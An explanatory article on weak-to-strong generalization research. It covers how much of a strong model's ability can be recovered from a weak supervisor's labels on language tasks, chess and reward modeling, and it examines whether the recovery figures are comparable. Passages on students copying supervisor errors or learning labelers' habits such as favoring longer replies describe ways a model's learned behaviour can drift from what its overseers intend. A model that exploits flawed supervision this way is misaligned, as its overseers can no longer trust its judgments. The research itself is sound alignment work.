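# Weak-to-strong generalization across tasks: why reward modeling recovered least, and what that means for funding

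## How the experiment works and what it measures

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong machine learning model, trained on a weaker model's answers, performs better than the weaker model. A team at OpenAI named the effect and, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), tested for it on language tasks, chess puzzles and preference data used to train ChatGPT. The size of the effect varied considerably across these tasks. This variation matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because the experiment is a small-scale version of a problem the field expects to face.

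In 2023, developers steered their models mainly by having people rate outputs and then reinforcing the highly rated ones in training. This works well as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Burns and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an assistant, more capable than any person, that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. The reviewer could still rate the assistant's work, but some unknown share of the ratings would be wrong. Burns and colleagues call people in this position weak supervisors.

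Researchers on scalable oversight try to improve the supervisor, for instance by having one model criticize another's work so that a human judge can see the flaws. Burns and colleagues instead leave the supervisor weak and test how much a strong model can learn from its flawed supervision.

Nobody could test that question on a superhuman model in 2023, because none existed. Earlier work had mostly stuck to theory and toy problems, or had studied people supervising the models of the day. The OpenAI team instead studied a similar gap in ability, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls this a simple analogy. Researchers can run the experiment with any pair of models on any task for which they have correct answers, and they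 get results quickly because they need no human participants.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared an architecture and learned to predict words from the same large, general body of text, but the computing power used for this pretraining varied by a factor of about ten million. OpenAI had given none of them the later training that makes a chat assistant. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not the older model called GPT-2.

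### Three training runs

Every measurement takes three rounds of finetuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on one particular task.

Burns and colleagues split the training examples in half. They finetuned a small model on one half, using the correct labels, and this model became the weak supervisor. It then predicted answers for the other half, and those predictions became the weak labels. The supervisor didn't label the examples it had trained on because it could have memorized their answers, which would have made its labels more accurate than its real ability warranted. For the language tasks, the researchers also kept examples about the same question or premise in the same half. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor and another 50,000 for it to label.

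Next they finetune a large model, the strong student, on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. In the simplest version, naive finetuning, the student trains with the ordinary loss and no added technique, and nothing marks which labels are wrong. On the language tasks and in reward modeling, each label is a probability rather than a yes or no, such as 0.9 or 0.55 that an answer is right. On chess, the label is only the single move the supervisor rates most likely.

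In the last run, Burns and colleagues finetune the same large pretrained model on correct labels. The result is the strong ceiling, which they describe as intuitively representing "everything the strong model knows" about the task. According to *What is weak to strong generalisation*, an explainer from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, the ceiling model learns from correct answers to the same questions that the supervisor labeled. If so, the student and the ceiling model differ only in the quality of their labels, and any shortfall in the student's performance comes from the weak supervision.

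All three models then take the same test, and the researchers mark it against the correct answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) note that these answers would be missing in the case they care about, where models solve tasks that people cannot evaluate. Having the answers also creates a risk that researchers will tune their methods to the test, and the team did check its results against them many times while developing its techniques. To limit this risk, it kept GPT-4 (the largest model) and about half of the language datasets out of that work.

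### Performance gap recovered

The three test scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In an invented example, the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student scored 60%, no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it scored 80%. It would be negative if the student did worse than its supervisor.

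In this example, the student got ten more questions right than the supervisor on a test of 100, so it must have correctly answered at least ten that the supervisor got wrong. Yet every label the student trained on came from that supervisor. The effect is worth measuring because ordinary training on a supervisor's answers would not obviously produce a student that outperforms the supervisor.

PGR has since become a common measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three-run procedure and formula, and lists other papers from 2024 that used the procedure. Because PGR is a ratio, it leaves out information such as how wide the gap was to begin with, which makes tasks harder to compare.

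### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The 2023 paper uses three kinds of task. A language task might involve checking whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, and a chess puzzle involves finding the best move. The third, reward modeling, is the closest to how developers train assistants.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some behaviors over others. In conversation, nobody can write a formula for how helpful a reply is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one to people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the basic recipe. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Finally, they have the language model generate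 responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise its scores.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), which Burns and colleagues cite for their own reward models, describes how such preferences are collected. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The reward model learns from the pairs in each ranking, and there are six pairs in a ranking of four responses and 36 in a ranking of nine. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a "correct" label here is one person's choice, and another person might well have chosen differently.

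RLHF is now only one part of an assistant's later training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction finetuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. RLHF now mostly handles style and subtler human preferences, which are hard to quantify.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, applied it to people's choices between short video clips of a system's behavior. For language models the items are two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives them. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

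P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A scores one point higher, the probability is about 0.73, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 0.88.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which a person chose one response and rejected the other, the loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is

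loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With natural logarithms, the loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, and each one pushes the two scores toward the order the person gave.

Both formulas use only the difference between scores. Adding five points to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore concludes that a reward model should be tested on comparisons it has not seen and on the behavior it leads to. Burns and colleagues use accuracy on human comparisons. They leave out the reinforcement learning step, so their PGR for this task measures how well a model predicts preferences, not how well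 an assistant trained on its scores would perform.

The three runs now carry over directly. A small reward model trains on half of the human comparisons. For each pair in the other half it produces a probability, and this probability replaces the human choice in the student's training data. Suppose the supervisor gives 0.7 to response A. In general, for a weak label q and a student's prediction p, the usual loss for such labels is

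loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

If q is 1, this is the earlier formula again. For any q, the loss is lowest when p equals q.

### Copying the errors or eliciting what is there

That last property is the reason for pessimism, because the loss is smallest when the student matches its supervisor exactly, including on the wrong labels. A large model has the capacity to do this, and with unlimited data and a perfect fit it would replicate the small one. In the invented example, it would score 60%, for a PGR of 0.

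The optimistic argument is that a large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, before it sees any weak labels. Burns and colleagues again use code as an example: a model that can write complicated programs should, intuitively, also have some representation of whether a program follows the user's instructions. The supervisor's labels then only need to show the model which task to do, and finetuning draws out an ability it already has. Researchers call this eliciting, and it links the experiment to an older theoretical problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to reveal what it has learned even when nobody can check the answer. If this were the labels' only effect, the student would reach 80% in the example, and PGR would be 1.

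The two arguments conflict when, for example, a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and regularly misreads sarcasm. The rule "Is the review positive?" fits most of its labels, but "Would the small model call it positive?" fits all of them, including those for sarcastic reviews. The labels therefore favor the second rule, while the student's pretraining may favor the first, since a model is far more likely to learn the tone of a review from ordinary text than the blind spots of one small model. The formulas don't determine which rule the student will learn in finetuning. That depends on how easy the supervisor's mistakes are to learn and how readily available the intended concept already is, both of which can change with the task.

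Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment differs from human supervision of superhuman models in two ways. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they will have trained on so much human text, whereas the 2023 models had no comparable practice in predicting small language models. Future models may therefore copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than the 2023 models copied a small model's. The 2023 models' pretraining data also contained many examples of human-level work on tasks like those in the tests. A superhuman ability might never appear in any text, and could be harder to elicit. Both differences would tend to make the 2023 measurements too optimistic.

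## The 2023 results on language tasks, chess and reward modeling

With naive finetuning, students outperformed their supervisors for almost every combination of model sizes on all three task types. How much of the gap they closed depended heavily on the task and on the sizes of both models. Burns and colleagues used supervisors with roughly a ten-millionth to a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and paired them with students of many sizes, up to GPT-4 itself. Each task therefore has a grid of PGR values, and a single figure describes only part of it.

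### Language tasks

The language tasks come from 22 popular datasets built by other researchers. SciQ, for example, contains science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. Others cover the sentiment of a text, common sense, or whether one sentence follows from another. Four come from a collection called ETHICS. In one of them, the model reads a request and an excuse for not fulfilling it, and has to classify the excuse as valid or invalid.

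Burns and colleagues turned all of the language tasks into yes-or-no tasks. They split each multiple-choice question into separate items that pair the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is correct. They kept the number of right and wrong answers about equal, so guessing scores 50%. The models give a probability that the answer is right instead of writing text, because the researchers replaced the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that has two outputs.

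The median performance gap recovered (PGR) across the 22 datasets was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. Median PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

The rise in PGR with student size is more surprising than the benefit of a better supervisor, because a larger student also has a higher ceiling. In the earlier invented example, the student closed half of the gap between 60% and 80%. A larger student with a ceiling of 90% would have to reach 75% to match that PGR, with labels no better than the first student's. On the language tasks, larger students typically recovered an even larger share of the gap than smaller ones. If this trend continued, a widening gap between people and their models would not by itself reduce the share of ability that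 human labels can recover.

The paper's figures for small supervisors paired with GPT-4 are hard to reconcile. The introduction says that GPT-4, trained on labels from a "GPT-2-level" model, typically recovers about half of the gap. A later passage gives a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor with the largest student. An appendix that compares these tasks with a modified version gives a PGR of about 20% for the unmodified tasks.

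For the widest gap, 25% is a safer figure than "about half" because it comes with a named pair of models and a named statistic. Both figures could be right if the GPT-2-level model is larger than the smallest supervisor, since PGR rises with supervisor size. But when Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's own predictions, they reported the same result, nearly 80%, for the GPT-2-level supervisor and for the smallest one. This suggests that the two descriptions refer to the same pair of models, in which case "about half" looks too high. It fits better with what the largest students achieved under somewhat stronger supervisors.

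Results also varied a lot between datasets, which the medians don't show. On some datasets, larger models eventually did worse even with correct labels. The four ETHICS datasets depend on human judgment much as preferences do, so it would be useful to know whether recovery was lower on them than on the science questions. Outsiders can't check this in the published charts, because the team replaced the dataset names with numbers in random order for confidentiality.

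The basic effect on language tasks also appears in openly available models, not only in OpenAI's private ones. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same three-run procedure on 21 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, and found consistent weak-to-strong generalization.

### Chess puzzles

The chess puzzles come from the website Lichess. Each puzzle gives a position and the best sequence of moves from it. Burns and colleagues asked the models only for the first move.

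In the chess task, the model reads the game so far as a list of moves in standard notation and writes the next one. In one easy puzzle, the list stops after White's 22nd move, and the correct continuation is "Qxc1+", which means the queen captures on c1 and gives check. The score is the share of the 5,000 test puzzles for which the model writes the correct move. Chess is the only one of the three tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of judging one.

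The models already had some chess ability because their pretraining data included games in the same notation. All of these games were between players with an Elo rating of at least 1800 (Elo is the usual measure of chess strength, and 1800 is the level of a good club player). The games record the moves people played, which are often not the best ones, whereas a puzzle requires the best move.

PGR on chess was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose substantially as the supervisor grew, and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, though, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on language tasks.

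The accuracy curves help to explain the fall. With the smallest supervisors the curves look flat, so larger students solved about as many puzzles as smaller ones, but their ceilings were much higher. In an invented example where students of every size score 30% under a supervisor that scores 20%, PGR would be 0.5 for a student with a ceiling of 40% and only about 0.17 for one with a ceiling of 80%. Burns and colleagues wrote in the 2023 paper that accuracy might even start to decline in the largest students, but they left that remark out of the 2024 conference version.

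Some chess students that learned from much weaker supervisors also did worse than the same model without any finetuning on puzzles. Burns and colleagues tested this by giving the pretrained models the move lists and having them continue the game, with no examples of the task (zero-shot evaluation). Zero-shot accuracy improved with model size.

A positive PGR doesn't show that weak supervision helped, because PGR compares the student with its supervisor rather than with the student before finetuning. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the large pretrained model 45% and its ceiling version 80%. If finetuning on weak labels leaves the large model at 35%, PGR is (35 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.25, even though the finetuning lowered the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. On chess, when the gap between supervisor and student was widest, the large model sometimes did better without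 finetuning on weak labels.

Even a supervisor that labeled every easy chess puzzle correctly, but labeled nothing else, would not have brought out a large model's full ability on hard puzzles. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned models only on easy puzzles, with correct answers. Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the puzzle and a player, and the team set the cutoffs for easy puzzles between 800 and 1300. The finetuned models beat the zero-shot baseline on the test set as a whole. The benefit often extended well beyond the training range, to puzzles rated 1500 or more, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

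### Reward modeling

The third task draws on a mixture of datasets used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each example is a conversation ending with a user message, followed by candidate replies that human labelers compared in pairs. The data are proprietary, so researchers elsewhere can't repeat this measurement exactly.

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the reply that the labeler preferred.

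In reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues report that PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor had nearly as much compute as the student. PGR stayed roughly constant as the compute gap widened, whereas it rose clearly on the language tasks and fell steeply in chess.

The students gained very little accuracy in absolute terms. All the models in the charts, including those trained on correct labels, scored between about 60% and 72%. If a supervisor scored 63% and the ceiling were 70%, a student with a PGR of 10% would score 63.7%, getting seven more comparisons right per thousand than its supervisor.

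Burns and colleagues also report a figure of 30–40% for reward modeling, which is easy to confuse with the ordinary result. They reached it by first training the student to generate the conversations in the dataset, then using the correct labels to choose the best moment to stop training. A real weak supervisor would not have those labels, so the ordinary result remains about 10%.

The reward modeling result worried Burns and colleagues most about RLHF. In the 2023 paper, they concluded that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". In the 2024 version, they changed "will likely" to "may". The data hadn't changed, but the weaker wording fits the data better because they never trained an assistant on any of the reward models.

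### How the ranking depends on the gap

The usual description of reward modeling as the task with the poorest recovery is fair for most pairs of models, but chess did worse when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. With the smallest supervisors, chess students recovered almost none of the performance gap, while reward modeling students recovered around a tenth. BlueDot's summary of the paper gives chess with very weak supervisors as the worst case.

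At narrow gaps, chess recovery could be above 40%, while reward modeling almost never exceeded 20%. Chess must therefore fall below reward modeling at some point as the gap widens, although the paper doesn't report where. Language tasks clearly recovered the most at the widest gaps, where they stayed above 20%. Their rank against chess at narrow gaps is less clear, because the paper gives no separate figure for language tasks there.

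Which end of the range matters more depends on how far ahead of their human supervisors future models will be, which nobody knows. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues say their alignment plan assumes that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. Their example is a gap of at most a factor of ten thousand in effective compute, which usually counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power. The widest gaps in the experiment were much larger, so the poor chess results with the smallest supervisors may be less relevant than they look.

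In reward modeling, recovery was low when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, and it remained low when the two were close in size. In chess, narrowing this gap solved much of the problem, which led the team to try crossing a wide gap in several short steps.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

The idea, which alignment researchers call bootstrapping, came before the experiment. Developers could align a slightly superhuman model, use it to help align a somewhat stronger one, and continue from there, instead of using human supervision to align a vastly superhuman model directly.

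Burns and colleagues tested it by putting two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. The supervisor labeled puzzles for the first intermediate model. Once finetuned, that model labeled puzzles for the second, which labeled puzzles for the final student. Each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles.

An invented example shows why this could work on chess. The supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three successively larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If training the largest model directly on the supervisor's labels recovers a tenth of the gap, that model reaches 26%. Suppose instead that each model trains on the labels of the one before it, and that each step recovers 40% of the gap between the labeler and the new model's ceiling. The first model then reaches 28%, the second about 41% and the third about 56%. Measured against the original supervisor,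 the last model's PGR is about 0.6.

Bootstrapping raised performance gap recovered (PGR) on chess, particularly for the larger students. Accuracy leveled off with direct training as the gap between supervisor and student grew, but kept rising with bootstrapping.

In preliminary experiments, the method produced only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling. In 2023, Burns and colleagues called this intuitive because chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between the weak and strong models grew, so only chess should benefit much from smaller steps. By 2024, they presented the same explanation as a conjecture.

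The more cautious wording seems right because the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out a gain on reward modeling. If every step in the invented example recovered 10%, the chain would still finish at about 31%, ahead of the 26% from direct training, since each labeler is a little better than the one before. The gain may be missing because reward modeling accuracies span such a small range that an improvement of this kind would be hard to detect. The intermediate models may also pass on errors copied from the first supervisor, which would make their labels less useful than their accuracy suggests. The 2024 version raises a related worry that repeated training on model-written labels could cause "model collapse", a gradual loss of quality in models trained on other models' output.

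Later work has given bootstrapping mixed support. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tried a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The strongest model was meant to learn a concept from the weak one, such as a style of answering, without becoming less accurate. The intermediate step reduced the damage from the weak labels, but too much remained. This is the same danger as in the zero-shot comparison on chess, where finetuning could leave a capable model worse than before.

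*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) poses a more direct challenge. It tested bootstrapping with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, already trained with reinforcement learning, taught models with up to 14 billion, either directly or through a chain of the sizes in between. All eight chains peaked below direct transfer, but the differences were small. The model with 3 billion parameters, for example, reached 60.4% through a chain and 61.4% directly, while the one with 14 billion reached 76.8% and 77.7%. Longer chains finished slightly lower than shorter ones.

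The 2026 experiment used a different training method, so it doesn't overturn the chess result, but it is evidence against treating bootstrapping as a general remedy for wide gaps between supervisor and student. The intermediate steps may have had less to fix in that experiment, because direct transfer kept improving as students grew, whereas direct finetuning on chess had stalled.

Chains also take more compute, because every intermediate model has to be trained and then used to label new data. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on improving weak labels before training starts, describes iterative chains and similar methods as effective but notes that they often need complex, multi-step pipelines. In the 2023 results, this extra work brought no gain in reward modeling.

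## Whether the three recovery figures can be compared

Language tasks, chess and reward modeling may differ in how much of a strong model's ability weak labels can bring out. But Burns and colleagues also trained and tested their models differently on each, and performance gap recovered (PGR) divides each student's gain by a gap that differs between tasks. They list the contrast between the language and reward modeling results as an open problem, and the differences in setup could explain part of it.

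### Differences in training

The paper's appendix gives the settings for each task.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | On held-out weak labels | None | None |
| Weak label | A probability | The supervisor's top move | A probability |
| What the model does | Judges an answer right or wrong | Writes a move | Scores each reply |
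| Student's training data | Half of each dataset | 50,000 puzzles | Half of the comparisons, total unpublished |
| What the PGR describes | Median over 22 datasets | One set of puzzles | One mixture of datasets |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the batch size is the number of examples a model processes between updates to its weights. Early stopping means using the version of the model that scored best on held-out examples during training. For the language tasks, that score measured agreement with the supervisor's labels, so the students got no help from correct labels.

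Early stopping matters because students can get worse as training goes on. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The language students had some protection against this decline, but the reward modeling students had none.

Burns and colleagues measured how much PGR was lost by training too long, using the correct labels to find the best stopping point. On language tasks, stopping there raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training and about 10 points compared with stopping on weak labels, so stopping on weak labels added roughly 5 points. In reward modeling, even the best stopping point typically added only about 5 points. Stopping on weak labels, the rule used for the language tasks, could hardly have done better. It would have raised reward modeling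 from about 10% to 15% at most, still below the median of about 25% on language tasks at the widest gap.

These corrections are typical values over many pairs of models. Students deteriorated most when the two models differed widely in size, so the correction for those pairs could be larger than 5 points.

The amount of training could also matter, since a very large dataset might push a student toward copying its supervisor. A chess student processed 250,000 examples in about 7,800 updates. A reward modeling student trained for a single epoch with larger batches, so it would need about 1.7 million comparisons to get as many updates. OpenAI hasn't published the number of comparisons, so outsiders can't tell which student trained for longer. Still, if too much training had caused the low figure for reward modeling, stopping at the best moment should have fixed most of the problem, but it added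 only about 5 points.

Too little training is harder to rule out. Reward modeling students close in size to their supervisors were typically still improving when their one epoch ended. A second epoch might have raised their PGR, but it might also have raised the ceiling.

The form of the labels probably hurt chess more than reward modeling, because a single move, unlike a probability, doesn't show how uncertain the supervisor was. Yet chess students recovered more than reward modeling students when supervisor and student were close in size. The chess labels may partly explain why chess recovered less than the language tasks, but they can't explain why reward modeling did so badly.

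The figures also weight their data differently. The median gives each of the 22 language datasets equal weight, while the PGR of a mixture gives more weight to data with a wide gap between supervisor and ceiling. Suppose half of a mixture comes from a dataset with a gap of 20 points and a PGR of 0.1, and half from one with a gap of 5 points and a PGR of 0.6. Students gain 2 points on the first and 3 on the second, so the PGR for the mixture is (2 + 3) / (20 + 5), or 0.2, although the two separate values average 0.35. Reward modeling students may have done well on some parts of the ChatGPT data without raising the overall PGR much. Students on some of the language datasets may also have recovered no more than the reward modeling students did.

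The bar chart that opens the 2023 paper is a particularly poor basis for comparison. The student is GPT-4 for a language task and for chess, but a smaller "3.5-level" model for reward modeling. The reward modeling ceiling in that chart also had an extra round of training on the text of the conversations, which the naive student didn't get. This widens the gap, so the naive student looks worse.

Using the same training recipe for every task would remove many of these differences. EleutherAI did this for its language datasets, with three epochs, the same batch size and early stopping on weak labels throughout. Recovery still varied strongly between datasets, so training settings can't be the only source of variation. EleutherAI didn't rerun chess or reward modeling. It also computed PGR from the probability that a model ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, while OpenAI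 used accuracy, so their values aren't directly comparable.

### What noisy preferences do to PGR

In the simplest case, errors in the test labels leave PGR unchanged. Unreliable test labels therefore may not explain the low figure for reward modeling, even though people often disagree about which of two replies is better.

Let p be the share of pairs in which a model picks the better reply, and let a be the probability that the recorded human choice is right. Assume that the labelers' mistakes are independent of the model's. With only two replies to choose from, the model matches the recorded choice when both are right or both are wrong:

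measured accuracy = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) = (2a − 1)p + (1 − a)

The term (1 − a) is the same for supervisor, student and ceiling, so subtracting one accuracy from another removes it. The factor (2a − 1) then multiplies both the top and the bottom of the PGR formula and cancels, unless a is 0.5, which means the labels are pure chance. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a more general version of this linear relationship, for any number of possible answers.

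In an invented example, the supervisor picks the better reply in 70% of pairs, the student in 73% and the ceiling model in 90%. The student gains 3 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.15. If the human labels are right 80% of the time, the measured accuracies are 62%, 63.8% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 and the student's gain from 3 points to 1.8, but PGR is still 0.15.

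Noise of this kind could explain why all the reward models in the 2023 charts scored between about 60% and 72%. The contractors who ranked replies for Ouyang and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time. If each contractor picks the better reply with probability a, independently of the others, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². A 73% agreement rate then implies that a is about 0.84, and measured accuracies of 60% and 72% would correspond to true accuracies of about 65% and 82%. The ChatGPT data may be more or less noisy than this, and some disagreement between labelers is a difference in taste, with no right answer.

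The noise does make PGR less precise. If the test in the invented example has 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the student's accuracy (the typical error due to the choice of test pairs) is about 1.0 point with perfect labels and 1.1 points with noisy ones. If we treat the other two scores as exact, the standard error of PGR is about 0.05 with perfect labels and 0.09 with noisy ones, because the noise shrinks the gap to 12 points. Restoring the original precision would take more than three times as many pairs.

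Errors in the training labels can also lower the ceiling. If the ceiling model in the example learned from noisy human choices and reached a true accuracy of only 85%, PGR would rise to 3/15, or 0.2, with no improvement in the student. A lower ceiling on its own therefore makes recovery look better, so it would not explain why reward modeling recovered least. In practice, the supervisor learns from noisy choices too, so its accuracy and the student's would also change.

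### When labelers' errors are not independent

The cancellation fails if people make more mistakes on the pairs where models also make more mistakes. Suppose the test divides evenly into easy pairs, which people always label correctly, and hard pairs, which they label correctly 60% of the time. The supervisor's true accuracy is 80% on the easy half and 60% on the hard half, and the ceiling model's is 95% and 85%. Their averages are 70% and 90%, as before.

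If the student improves only on the easy pairs, from 80% to 86%, its true average is 73% and its true PGR is 0.15. Measured against the human labels, the averages are 66% for the supervisor, 69% for the student and 76% for the ceiling, so measured PGR is 0.30. If the student improves only on the hard pairs, from 60% to 66%, true PGR is again 0.15, but measured PGR is 0.06. The second case seems a realistic risk for reward modeling, because a more capable model may well show its advantage on pairs that people also find hard to judge.

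The ceiling model can also score higher by learning the labelers' habits. It trains on choices from the same source as the test labels, so if those labelers tend to favor longer replies, it can learn to favor them too. Part of the performance gap would then come from such habits, and a student that failed to recover that part might not be a worse judge of replies as a result. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports length patterns in public preference data: the preferred reply is the longer one in 59% of pairs in one dataset about helpfulness, but in only 34% of pairs in one about responsible behavior. Length may sometimes be a real merit or fault, so these figures don't show how many of the choices were mistakes.

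The errors in weak labels clearly depend on the student's errors. If they were independent, the weak labels would on average identify the same best stopping point as the correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the point picked using weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points below the best, though Burns and colleagues note that noise in the tests may slightly inflate the best scores.

### When the gap is too small

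PGR becomes unstable as the supervisor's performance approaches the ceiling, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Le and colleagues, who tested reward models on public preference data, report values as extreme as 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%.

The positive value comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful replies. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and a student trained with the confidence loss 89.20%. On the 1,222 test pairs, the ceiling model got about one more pair right than the supervisor, and the student got about fifteen more than the supervisor. The ratio is calculated correctly, but the student's gain over the supervisor was 1.23 percentage points.

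Each score is an average over three training runs, and the ceiling model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.42 points across those runs. With the student's accuracy unchanged at 89.20%, PGR would have been about 250% if the ceiling model's average had been 0.42 points higher, and about −360% if it had been 0.42 points lower, because the ceiling model would then have scored below the supervisor.

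The negative value comes from Anthropic Helpful, a dataset of 2,332 test pairs. The supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling 71.31%, a difference of about six pairs. The student was trained with SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model picks the label. It scored 67.63%, getting about 80 fewer pairs right than its supervisor. That is a real failure, but "−1,315.4%" gives little idea of its size. Other recovery figures in the same results reach about 4,200% and −1,600%.

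The same problem arises outside preference data. In Guo and Yang's *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), naive finetuning produced a PGR of about −2.4 on both grade-school mathematics and a test of ethical judgment. The student scored 2.4 percentage points below its supervisor in mathematics (9.2% against 11.6%) and 18.5 points below it on the ethics test (60.5% against 79.0%). The two PGRs are similar only because the gap between the supervisor and the strong model's ceiling was much wider on the ethics test.

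If the supervisor outperforms the ceiling model, the sign of PGR is also misleading. On a commonsense task in Guo and Yang's paper, the supervisor scored 89.4%, the ceiling model 89.1% and the student 90.0%. The student beat both, yet the formula gives −2. Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid in such cases and leave it out. EleutherAI also excluded four language datasets on which all three models scored almost perfectly.

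Even with a comfortable gap between supervisor and ceiling, PGR and accuracy can rank students differently. Burns and colleagues ran a small image classification experiment in which a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy labeled pictures for two stronger student models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was about 42%.

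The reward modeling gap in the 2023 paper was so narrow that any single recovery value is doubtful. In the earlier example, with a supervisor at 63%, a student at 63.7% and a ceiling at 70%, the student gains only 0.7 points. If the test had 5,000 comparisons, as many as the chess test had puzzles, the standard error of the student's accuracy would also be about 0.7 points. But errors of that size would scatter the recovery values in both directions, making some very high. The values were consistently low, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although the pairs of models probably shared a test set and therefore some of the same error.

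### Data that outsiders can't use

Burns and colleagues released code for weak-to-strong experiments. The language datasets and chess puzzles come from public sources, so other researchers can run the procedure on them with their own models. They cannot run it on the ChatGPT comparisons, which are proprietary.

The missing data would let researchers settle several of the doubts about that result. They could train reward models for two epochs, with early stopping, and report PGR separately for each dataset in the mixture. They could also ask a second group of people to label the test pairs, and check whether the disagreements occur on pairs where the student differs from its supervisor. Researchers can use public preference data to test whether low recovery is common, but a higher figure there wouldn't prove the 2023 figure wrong, because the conversations, labelers and models would all be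 different.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a later paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared tasks under more similar conditions. The researchers used the same two models for chat preferences, mathematics and coding, turned all three into yes-or-no tasks, and chose the models partly because the gap between them was substantial. Most existing methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. This counts against the idea that preferences are uniquely hard to recover, though judging whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem is correct may be harder than most of the 2023 language tasks.

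### What survives of the ranking

The most secure part of the 2023 ranking is that language tasks recovered more than reward modeling. The largest students on language tasks often recovered more than half of the gap, while reward modeling almost never exceeded 20%. Most of that difference remains after a correction of about 5 points for early stopping. At the widest gaps, the lead is smaller, about 25% against 10%. Early stopping could explain a third or more of that lead, and dependent errors in the human labels could explain some of the rest.

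Chess probably did better than reward modeling when supervisor and student were close in size, since it recovered over 40% even though its labels didn't show how confident the supervisor was. The remaining uncertainty is that chess students trained for five epochs and reward modeling students for only one. With the smallest supervisors, reward modeling did better than chess, but its lead rests on accuracy gains of perhaps a percentage point. Language tasks also beat chess with the smallest supervisors, but they had early stopping and more informative labels. The size of their lead is uncertain without a measurement of how much early stopping would have helped chess.

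The three figures aren't directly comparable, because each is a percentage of a different gap, measured against labels of different quality. A PGR of 50% on language tasks and 10% in reward modeling doesn't mean that weak supervision works five times as well on language tasks.

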